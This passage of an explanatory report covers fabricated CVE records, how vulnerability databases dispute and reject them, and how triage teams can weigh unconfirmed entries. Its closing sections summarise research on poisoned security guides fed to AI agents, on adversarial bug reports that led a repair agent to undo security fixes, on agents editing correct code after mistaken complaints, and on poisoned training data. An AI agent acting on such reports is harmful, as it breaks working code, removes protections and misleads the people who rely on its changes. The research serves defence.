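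Summaries can still reveal a pattern across many papers. In 2012 Carlisle showed that the patient groups in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper random assignment. The investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

The proof of concept is the closest equivalent to the spreadsheet, but it allows a stronger test because a curator can run it and repeat the experiment, often for a few dollars. An editor who checks a spreadsheet examines only a record of the trial, and a skilled forger could invent a more convincing one.

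People who combine published trials into medical reviews often have no patient data, so they rely on checklists. One checklist, INSPECT-SR, covers retractions and other notices about the paper, how the researchers registered and ran the trial, problems in the text and figures, and whether the results are plausible. Reviewers use it to judge how far they can trust a trial, without having to prove fraud. Using a similar tool from the Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth Group, reviewers concluded that 95 of 374 trials (25%) should be excluded. Removing them changed 14 of the 18 reviews concerned, six in important ways.

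These reviewers exclude trials they consider "not trustworthy enough", even when they can't show that anyone invented them. Vulnerability curators should be slower to exclude undetermined reports. A review is often still useful without one doubtful trial, but if a CVE record is missing, users may get no warning of a real flaw.

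## Rejecting and retracting false entries

Some fabricated reports will pass every check and be published. Someone then has to correct the record and get the correction to everyone who copied it. CNAs seldom retract published records. They rejected 85 records labelled 2025 after publication, and the SQLite sender's 54 fabricated advisories equal nearly two-thirds of that number.

### Four ways to correct a record

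The mildest correction is to update the record. Under the CVE Program's current rules, a CNA should update a record that contains materially incorrect information. This suits a record that describes a real flaw but gives the wrong version number or an inflated score. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026) discusses the controversy over `ip`, a JavaScript package whose developer objected to a critical score in 2024. GitHub left the advisory in place but lowered the severity, though only in its own database.

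A CNA can also mark a record as disputed, which keeps it published with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. According to the CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, the programme used to write "** DISPUTED **" at the start of the description and add a note at the end, so anyone who copied the description also copied the warning. The tag is tidier, but a scanner has to be programmed to read it. CVE Program members must show the tag and the explanation when they display a record, but this rule does not bind scanner companies outside the programme.

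Rejection goes further by marking an identifier as not to be used, though the identifier itself remains. The CNA must give a reason, and the rules list "determining that no Vulnerability exists" as a common one for rejecting a published record. The rules allow rejection but don't require it, so a CNA that leaves an invented flaw on the list has probably done no more than ignore the advice to correct errors.

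A CNA can reverse a rejection. MITRE reserved CVE-2026-25251 on 1 February 2026 and rejected it nine days later because "the information source is under review", but said it might publish the record later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25251 REJECTED* (2026) preserves the notice.

GitHub's database and OSV withdraw entries instead of rejecting them. Both use the same file format, which has a field for the time of withdrawal. The original description can stay in the file, so a tool that ignores this field will treat a withdrawn advisory as still valid.

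### How a dispute proceeds

The formal way to challenge a record is a dispute. The CVE Program (2022) set out the procedure in version 1.0 of its dispute policy:

1. The supplier, or a third party with a valid point of view, sends written reasons to the CNA responsible for the record, preferably with evidence. One accepted ground is that the record is inaccurate. Another is that it lacks the information someone would need to re-create the vulnerability.
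2. The CNA acknowledges the dispute within three business days.
3. It decides within the next five business days, or tells the parties that it needs longer. If the extension exceeds 15 business days, the dispute may go to the Root above the CNA.
4. If the CNA agrees, it changes the record. If it refuses, or the change does not satisfy the disputing party, that party can appeal to the Root and then to the top-level Root. Each follows the same procedure.
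5. The Council of Roots may then take the case, and its decision is final. If it declines, the top-level Root's decision stands.

If a dispute succeeds but the CNA still refuses to change its record, the CNA of last resort adds the disputed tag, but only after the appeals end. Each level can take eight business days even without an extension, so four levels can take 32 business days, or more than six weeks. The 2022 policy does not require anyone to mark the record during the appeals.

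The Board approved a revised policy on 2 July 2025 because many people had compared the process to a "black box". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), the revision brought clearer guidelines and official definitions of terms such as "adjudicator". The company Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023) had called the first version broken after trying to use it. It suspected that a reported flaw in a WordPress plugin had never existed, and it hoped a dispute would produce the details missing from the report.

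The appeals process has fewer steps for MITRE's own records. MITRE says suppliers and third parties file these disputes with the MITRE top-level Root, so the first appeal against a MITRE decision goes to MITRE. It also says disputes after publication are more common than those before, and that they can arise when the supplier had no security process or communication failed.

Richard Hipp learned of the SQLite records on 29 July, and MITRE rejected them on 31 July. The formal dispute process would have been slower, since under the 2022 time limits a dispute filed on 29 July could have waited until 10 August for a first decision.

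Few disputes end in rejection. runZero's analysis, by the CVE Board member Tod Beardsley, counted the outcomes for three years of records:

| Year in identifier | Rejected after publication | Disputed at the time of the count | Rejected after being disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 69 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 108 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 85 | 120 | 18 |

CNAs later rejected 12% of the disputed records from 2023, 44% from 2024 and 13% from 2025, taking the last two columns together. The true shares may be lower, because the count leaves out records that lost the tag and stayed published. Beardsley suggests that disputes may be rare because the process is so tiresome that only very annoyed people bother, or because most records are basically fine, and the counts fit either explanation.

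The disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. Some visible disputes are healthy, according to a later episode of the same podcast, described in the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). But a contributor to the oss-sec mailing list complained that disputes often stay "perpetually open" and that most users of CVE data have no clear way to tell disputed records apart or decide how urgent they are.

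### An old curl bug

Daniel Stenberg had a dispute of this kind in 2023, before curl became a CNA. It concerned `--retry-delay`, an option that sets how many seconds curl waits before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplied the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds without checking whether the result was too large to store. On systems that store such numbers in 32 bits, any delay longer than about 24.8 days overflowed, and curl might then retry much too soon.

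Curl's developers fixed a bug in 2019, the year it was reported. Four years later it appeared on the CVE list as CVE-2020-19909, and the NVD gave it a score of 9.8. SecurityBrief US lists it among several examples of serious-looking records for trivial problems. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE kept it but marked it as disputed, with a note that the bug might in theory cause a denial of service if curl's early retries overloaded another system, though this was not very plausible. The NVD later cut its score to 3.3.

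The record was probably also part of a batch. According to ThreatDown, Dan Lorenc of the software company Chainguard noticed that an unknown party had submitted a group of backdated records with high scores. It looked to him as if a bot or AI had collected old bug reports and code changes and filed them as vulnerabilities without contacting the maintainers.

CVE-2020-19909 described a real function, overflow and fix, so it was not a fabricated report and would have passed a code lookup. Only its security impact was doubtful, and MITRE could point to a scenario, however strained, in which the overflow harmed someone. The SQLite records had no such scenario, because a function that doesn't exist can't harm anyone. That difference may explain the two outcomes just as well as outside pressure does.

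Outside pressure probably contributed to the rejection as well. JFrog published its analysis at about the same time, and SUSE and several security analysts had already looked at the records. Most maintainers who find a single false record against their project will not have this much help. Hipp complained that MITRE accepts records without any validation but requires validation to take one down.

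Asking for evidence before removing an entry is reasonable, but MITRE asked for so little before publication that the maintainers had to prove a stranger's claim was false.

### How a rejection reaches the copies

The official CVE list is quick to show a rejection. The downloadable version is refreshed about every seven minutes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE List V5*, and the NVD usually copies changes to the list within an hour or so. Other copies of the SQLite batch, and of the LibRaw records that came with it, took longer or changed only in part:

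| Copy or page | After MITRE's rejection on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| OSV entry for CVE-2026-51302 | Still described a real flaw when last modified on 1 August |
| German and Dutch government advisories | Withdrawn by 4 August |
| Red Hat data file for CVE-2026-51304 | Dated 4 August, and still listed one product as affected and four as fixed |
| Red Hat ticket for a LibRaw record | Still open on 6 October, 67 days later |

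The date for the government advisories comes from *CVE-2026-51294*, a page by the cloud security company Wiz about another of the SQLite records. Although the record was rejected and the flaw doesn't exist, the page still gives it a severity score of 0.0, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and an exploit prediction score of about 0.145%. The prediction score is an estimated chance of about one in 700 that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days.

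Automatic copies should be easier to correct than text that a person added, because the software that fetched the false record can also fetch the rejection. Red Hat's page on CVE-2026-51300, like its page on CVE-2026-51296, still opens with a description of the invented flaw, so a program that extracts only the first paragraph will miss the correction below it.

Corrections made downstream can also fail to reach MITRE. Fedora's package maintainer dismissed two of the SQLite records on 28 July, three days before MITRE rejected them. He closed one ticket less than five hours after Red Hat's staff opened it, as Nair's *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (2026) shows. No procedure passed his answer from Fedora's bug tracker to MITRE, or even to the rest of Red Hat.

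A long publishing queue could delay the withdrawal of false entries. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that advisories published in individual repositories rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000. From mid-April, processing times for the central database grew to about a week, and then to several weeks for a meaningful share of entries. These figures cover new advisories, but if withdrawals wait in the same queue, a false alert could stay up for weeks after the CVE list has dropped it.

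Nobody appears to have measured these delays for a large sample of rejected records. MITRE's data make this difficult because 87% of its recent records carry the wrong publication time, as Gooding reported. The errors come from an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027. In February 2026, the CVE Program reformatted the dates in about 200,000 older records but did not correct any wrong times.

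The error from using a record's stated publication time matters more when the interval being measured is short. MITRE rejected the SQLite records 111 hours after their stated publication time, midnight on 27 July, and 95 hours after the first known copy, made that afternoon. That difference is tolerable. For Fedora's tickets, the same two starting points give 37 and 22 hours. The stated time is useless for measuring the delay of a copy that normally arrives within an hour.

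Researchers can avoid the problem by using the history of the CVE list's public repository, which records when each file changed. Beardsley had to use it for his counts because a CVE record doesn't include an easy history of its changes. Researchers could take a few hundred rejected identifiers from that history and check OSV, GitHub and the main scanners daily until each false entry disappeared.

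### How journals retract papers

Journals correct their records far more slowly. When a reader reports a suspicious paper, the editor normally asks the authors to explain and may request their data. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the editor often asks the authors' university to investigate, since a journal can't search a laboratory or question its staff. The university may take months or years, and it has its own reputation to protect. Meanwhile, the journal can publish an "expression of concern", a public warning like the disputed tag.

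*Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted papers and found that they were retracted an average of 32.9 months after publication. The average was 23.8 months for papers published after 2002, but that figure leaves out recent papers that journals had yet to retract. MITRE dealt with the SQLite records in under four days, but its task was much simpler because anyone could check the claims against public code.

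Hindawi and its owner, Wiley, moved faster by handling the papers in batches. Hindawi announced its first 500 or so retractions in September 2022. In 2023, it accounted for more than 8,000 of the record 10,000-plus retractions across all publishers (Van Noorden, *More than 10,000 research papers were retracted in 2023*, 2023). By May 2024, Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 Hindawi papers and was closing 19 journals, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Flood of Fake Science Forces Multiple Journal Closures* (2024).

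Hindawi managed this partly by lowering what it had to prove. In its standard notice, it listed signs of manipulation, such as irrelevant citations, incoherent text and compromised peer review, and said that one or more applied. It said it could no longer vouch for the paper, but had not investigated whether the authors knew about or took part in the manipulation. This saved Hindawi from thousands of separate misconduct inquiries, but an honest author whose paper had landed in a corrupt special issue might get the same notice as a paper mill's customer, without learning which signs applied.

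A mistaken batch rejection on the CVE list would deprive users of warnings about real flaws, besides removing entries from the finders' CVs. A vulnerability database therefore has more reason than a journal to go back through the rejected batch and restore the genuine entries.

### Papers that people cite after retraction

Retraction doesn't stop people from using a paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) covers 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished their manuscripts before the notice appeared, but that doesn't explain citations made more than a year or two later.

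Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report*, studied a trial of omega-3 fatty acids that was still being cited more than a decade after a journal retracted it in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations that they could examine in context, 107 did not mention the retraction. The citing authors may have been careless, but the retraction notice was also hard to find, because only one of the eight databases tested consistently led readers from its search results to the full notice.

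Publishers have tried to fix this in two ways. The Retraction Watch database collects retractions from all publishers in one place. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for most scientific papers, bought it in 2023 and made it free to use. The reference manager Zotero checks a reader's saved papers against the database and flags any that have been retracted, even if they were saved years before the retraction. In 2024 the US standards body NISO also recommended that publishers put "RETRACTED" in the paper's title, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, make the notice free to read, and send the new status to other databases in a standard form.

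CVE users already have a central list of rejected entries, like the list of retracted papers that Retraction Watch had to build for science. Zotero checks its users' libraries against the Retraction Watch list and warns them about retracted papers, but CVE users mostly lack an equivalent. A vulnerability scanner could check its open tickets against each day's rejections, close those based on rejected entries, and send the owner the reason.

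The two fields also treat the original text differently. A retracted paper normally stays online, marked as retracted, so readers can still see its claims. In a rejected CVE record, the reason for rejection replaces the description. This prevents software that doesn't check a record's status from acting on the old claim, but it makes it harder to learn what the mistake was. Keeping the old text in a linked archive would serve both purposes.

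### A procedure for a fabricated batch

The CVE rules treat each record separately, and they contain no procedure for a batch. One could work as follows.

1. **Freeze the batch.** Once a curator has shown that a record's central claim is impossible, the CNA stops publishing requests from the same sender. A wrong version number should not be enough. MITRE was still publishing records from the July sender on 30 July, two days after Fedora had closed its first tickets. The CVE list has no "under review" status for records that are already public, so the CNA must choose between the disputed tag, which many scanners may ignore, and a provisional rejection. Provisional rejection is better when no supplier or second finder has confirmed anything in the batch, and MITRE's notice on CVE-2026-25251 already supplies the wording.

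2. **Check every record and restore the real ones.** At ten minutes each, one person could look up the code cited in all 55 advisories in a little over nine hours. The CNA should publish a date for finishing, and the eight business days of the dispute policy would be a reasonable limit. One of the 55 described a real bug, and nothing in the accounts of the July rejection indicates that MITRE went back for it.

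3. **Re-examine the sender's earlier records.** Outsiders often can't tell who requested an identifier, but the CNA can search its own requests. Hindawi's inquiry grew from one special issue to thousands of papers in this way. The records that Lorenc noticed in 2023 would have been a natural place to look once Stenberg had complained about one of them.

4. **Publish the actual reason.** MITRE's notice on the SQLite records, that each "was not a security issue", would fit a harmless real bug equally well. "The function named in this report does not exist in SQLite 3.41.0" takes one more line, and any reader can check it.

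5. **Keep the identifier.** Companies will have copied it into tickets, reports and lists of exceptions. Someone who looks it up next year needs to find the rejection and not an empty page, and a CNA that reused the number would attach all those old tickets to a different flaw.

6. **Tell those who added something.** Automatic copies need only a correct feed. CISA, Red Hat and the national centres had added scores or text of their own, and a person at each has to take these back. The CNA could send them one message listing the whole batch and ask for a reply when they have finished.

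The last step is the most likely to fail. MITRE does not control the copies, has no list of everyone who holds one, and already has more requests than it can examine closely. A public feed of rejections with reasons would at least let others correct their copies without waiting for an email.

### Suppliers who want a real flaw removed

The faster a CNA rejects records on request, the more useful the procedure becomes to a supplier who wants the record of an embarrassing flaw removed, and to an attacker who is exploiting that flaw. The attacker can request removal too, because almost anyone with a plausible argument can open a dispute.

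The CNA can limit the danger by requiring evidence that an outsider can check. For SQLite, the evidence was the tagged source code, so nobody had to rely on Hipp's word. A supplier could in principle alter an old release in its own repository, so a careful curator would compare it with a copy held by a Linux distributor. If the product's code is secret, the supplier's denial is just another unverified claim, so the record should stay published as disputed, with both sides' reasons, until a second organisation can test the product.

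VulDB has a sensible process for disputes over its own entries. Anyone who disputes an entry must give reasons and proof, and VulDB adds their statement to the public entry. If the objection is reasonable, VulDB flags the entry as disputed, and its data feed passes the flag to software. VulDB rejects the CVE record only if the entry is entirely wrong. Because the statement is public, the person who found a flaw can respond if a supplier lies to hide it.

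Other CNAs provide a second safeguard. According to the CVE Program's Board minutes, one CNA took a researcher's complaint about a supplier to MITRE and eventually published the record itself. But a dishonest or careless CNA could use the same freedom to republish a claim that the supplier had disproved, so the second CNA should have to answer the supplier's evidence before publishing.

Board members have also disagreed about what to do with records that stay disputed permanently. According to the CVE Program's minutes of another meeting, some wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others saw more value in showing users both views. Showing both views works for a case like CVE-2020-19909, where informed people could disagree about how much a real bug mattered. It would have worked poorly for the SQLite records, because a hospital would take a disputed tag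 to mean that experts disagree, and no expert who had looked at the code thought those flaws were real.

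## Using a database that may contain false entries

A rejection can take days to reach a scanner, so a security team often has to act on a record that nobody has confirmed or refuted. Suppose a hospital's scanner opens a critical ticket for the image library in its patient portal. The record cites only one web page, and the library's maintainers haven't commented.

The team should first check whether the portal contains the library, which they can do without trusting anyone's report. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE Program's July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make a scanner's matching unreliable, so someone should look at the installed files, note the exact version and check whether the portal ever passes uploaded pictures to the library. If the library isn't there, the team can close the ticket without deciding whether the flaw exists.

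If the library is there, the team can next check the supplier's advisory page, its release notes and the Linux distributor's page to see whether the supplier confirms the flaw. The team can weigh the answer as a curator would. A confirmation is enough, a denial needs a reason that the team can check, and silence means little in the first few days.

### Copies that look like confirmation

A search for the identifier will usually turn up other sites, but they may all repeat one claim. Within two days, CVE-2026-51302 seemed well supported, but every copy and score relied on one GitHub advisory. Nobody who had copied or scored the record by then had reported reading the code, running the attack or seeing someone use it. The team should check what each source examined and count only those that did at least one of these things.

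People copy corrections too. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* reports that the SQLite flaws were false, but its only reference is Berger's analysis, so it adds no independent evidence. It also gives the severity as 10.0 without mentioning that this was Red Hat's score. Red Hat's later analysis and SQLite's developers do independently support Berger's findings.

### Fixes and evidence of attacks

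If the fix is a small, routine upgrade, the team can install it without first confirming that the flaw is real. Chris Nims of Capital One told the July forum that engineers can spend longer working out whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. One of the false SQLite records listed a genuine SQLite release as the fix, and installing that release would normally have taken little work. This approach is less helpful when no fix exists, because the team must then choose between switching off a feature, taking the portal offline and changing the code itself.

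CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list is the most useful public evidence of real attacks. According to SC Magazine's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable proof that attackers have used it or tried to, and a patch or other remedy to be listed. CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving the evidence. An invented flaw would have trouble meeting these conditions, but because attempts count, people trying out a useless proof of concept could in theory create misleading evidence.

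A flaw's absence from the list is much weaker evidence than its presence. The list held 1,814 flaws in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, while CNAs published more than nine times that many records in November. Most real flaws will never appear on the list, and the first victims of a new attack are hit before the flaw is listed. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* describes the list as an "input" to an organisation's priorities.

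Once CISA lists a flaw, federal agencies may have only a weekend to deal with it. Ferris (2026), in *CISA*, reports that the agency added flaws in Collabora and VeloCloud products on Friday 23 October, with a Monday deadline. *CISA Flags Exploited Cisco, Citrix, Fortinet Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives a September deadline that fell on a Saturday. These deadlines don't bind a private hospital, but they are a reasonable guide to how quickly it should act.

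*CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, after its June order to set patching priorities by risk.

### What a day's delay costs

Suppose the image library's record names a fixed version. Installing it tonight would cost $20,000 in overtime and several hours of portal downtime. A planned upgrade tomorrow would cost $5,000, and checking the record in the meantime would cost $500. A successful attack would cost $2 million, a hundred times as much as patching tonight. These figures are illustrative, but a missed flaw can realistically cost far more than an unnecessary patch.

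The team also has to consider how likely each outcome is. Let *p* be the chance that the flaw is real, and *q* the chance that, if it is, someone successfully attacks the portal within the day. If a day's checking settles whether the flaw is real, the expected cost of waiting is:

$500 + *p* × ($5,000 + *q* × $2,000,000)

The team could also block picture uploads while it waits. Suppose that costs another $1,000 and prevents 90% of attacks.

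| Situation | *p* | *q* | Patch tonight | Wait a day | Block uploads and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed, no sign of attacks | 50% | 0.1% | $20,000 | $4,000 | $4,100 |
| Unconfirmed, portal easy to attack | 50% | 2% | $20,000 | $23,000 | $6,000 |
| Confirmed, attackers using it | 100% | 10% | $20,000 | $205,500 | $26,500 |

If there is a 50% chance that the flaw is real, waiting has a lower expected loss than patching tonight unless the chance of an attack that day exceeds 1.7%. Blocking uploads is a good compromise when the team is unsure of both probabilities. Raising the chance that the flaw is real from 50% to 100% only doubles the expected loss from an attack, whereas evidence of attacks can raise it a hundredfold. A listing in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog should therefore outweigh most remaining doubts about a record.

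Waiting a day carries far less risk than ignoring the record. A constant 0.1% daily chance of attack adds up to about 31% over a year, and the expected loss is about $306,000 if the record is as likely to be genuine as false. Whoever decides to wait should schedule the next check.

### Fake threat reports in 2021

Many organisations also have software that reads security reports automatically. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested what false reports could do to people and to such software. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on security news, technical reports about hacking groups and 16,000 CVE records. They then gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it invent the rest. One result named a real WordPress plugin but gave the wrong version and the wrong kind of attack.

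Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each judged 28 real texts and 28 fakes. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as true and 206 of the 280 real texts, so they could not tell the two apart. The paper gives their accuracy as 36.8%, but the figures in its table work out at 47.5%. The participants were not allowed to look anything up, so the test shows how plausible the fakes sounded, not whether a team that checked its sources would have believed them.

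The researchers also gave a fake text to a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. The text was about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers compromised a company's network-monitoring software. The program extracted the false claim that the attackers had used a technique called "clicks an icon". A later search for attacks using that technique returned SolarWinds, and a search for SolarWinds returned the invented technique along with real ones. This was a single demonstration, but it shows how a false sentence can become a database entry that no longer looks doubtful.

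### False guides for AI security agents

More recent experiments use agents that look up security documents and then act on them. For *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) wrote false guides to security problems and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Eleven concerned real CVE records and typically described a protection that would supposedly block an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the guides to three well-documented flaws. It accepted all seven guides that covered newer flaws and made claims about how the software behaves when it runs, which the agent could not see. It rejected the eleventh, about the Redis database, although an older model had accepted it.

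Park and colleagues conclude that an agent rejects a false claim when it has evidence against it, such as source code, and tends to accept one it can't check. This is plausible, but their argument is partly circular because they classified the claims partly by whether the agents had accepted them. In five hacking-contest puzzles, acceptance of false claims fell from 100% to about zero when the agent was told to separate what it could verify from what it couldn't. Retrieving more documents helped only when some of them were correct, which is a serious limitation for a new CVE record because its copies may all repeat the same mistake.

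Unlike the SQLite records, some of these guides led agents to dismiss real flaws. An automated reader should therefore require good evidence to close a ticket as well as to act on one.

Scoring sources by credibility is another possible defence. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, adapted the method that Google used to rank web pages, giving a document more credit when later documents continue its discussion. Their system correctly answered four of five test questions about hacking groups. It rightly gave no answer to the fifth, for which it had found only false documents. But such a score would probably have made the SQLite records more convincing, because the false claims appeared on the sites of NIST and Red Hat. Jia and colleagues also point out that a citation does not imply agreement, since a document may cite another to refute it.

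### When a repair agent gets a bad report

None of the experiments described here used a fabricated CVE record to test Berger's warning about AI agents altering working code, but in several, agents made similar mistakes with other reports.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that developers had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran a smaller, similar test in which four models edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs.

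Gloaguen and colleagues found that telling agents to reproduce the bug first was not enough. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, left the code alone in 60.5% of cases without that instruction and 47.5% with it. Adding that the agent could stop if there was nothing to fix raised the figure to 88.5%. The same wording made agents too passive when a bug was only partly fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 18.7% of those cases, down from 29.3%, although all of them still needed a repair.

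*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar trade-off in an October experiment. Standard agents edited files after more than half of mistaken complaints. One model with rules to stand firm left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid reports about unfinished work. When the model kept a separate list of which requirements it had met before it read the complaint, it attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports while protecting the finished parts.

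Deliberately false reports can do more damage. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, sent 51 such reports to a repair agent working on copies of five Python projects. The agent wrote a patch for every one, and 46 patches did what the attacker wanted. In 13 of 14 attempts, a report complaining about a security fix led the agent to undo it. The projects' tests showed no new failures for 35 of the 51 patches, and the best filter flagged only 24 reports. Generating a report cost about $0.0003, while each repair attempt cost $0.87, nearly 3,000 times as much.

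These results make Berger's warning credible, but they don't show how often it would come true. The agent in the last experiment used a model from 2025, and a newer one might do better. An agent might also notice that a function is missing more easily than that a bug is already fixed.

### Rules for automated readers

An automated reader needs to know where a claim came from and who has checked it. For CVE-2026-51302, a useful entry early on 29 July would have looked like this:

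```
claim:      SQLite 3.41.0 uses memory after freeing it
origin:     advisory in a new GitHub repository
copies:     CVE list, NVD, Dutch cyber security centre
scores:     CISA 9.8, Red Hat 10.0
code check: none known
supplier:   no confirmation found
status:     unconfirmed
```

Readers should count several copies of the same report as one source. Each entry should also link to the original text, since a summary may misstate it. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found that models summarising real threat reports can confuse incidental details with the main findings, even without an attacker.

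Before changing any code, an agent that reads an entry should confirm that the product is installed and that the cited function exists in the installed version. If either is missing, the agent should leave the code alone and ask a person. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test that a team could copy, in which an agent audits a list of installed packages and receives an advisory, with a severity score of 9.9, for a package that isn't on the list.

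A false report can cite real code, so finding the function it names is not enough to justify a change. The reader should also have to reproduce the flaw or find the supplier's confirmation, and its instructions should make clear that changing nothing can be the right result. A person should approve any change, particularly one that removes an earlier security fix. Nims said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, but people still reviewed them.

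It is also safer for a model to look up vulnerability records when it needs them than to learn them in training. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) used poisoned training data to make small models consistently dismiss genuine alerts about one user. Database maintainers can withdraw a false record in seconds, but removing what a model has learned from that record is much harder.

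Anyone or any tool using the database should check for rejections and disputes every day, and again just before acting on an entry. Each ticket, blocked feature and code change should carry the CVE identifier that prompted it, so that the team can find them all if the entry is rejected. Closing the ticket won't undo code changes an agent has already made, so someone has to review them and reverse any that were made only because of the false entry.
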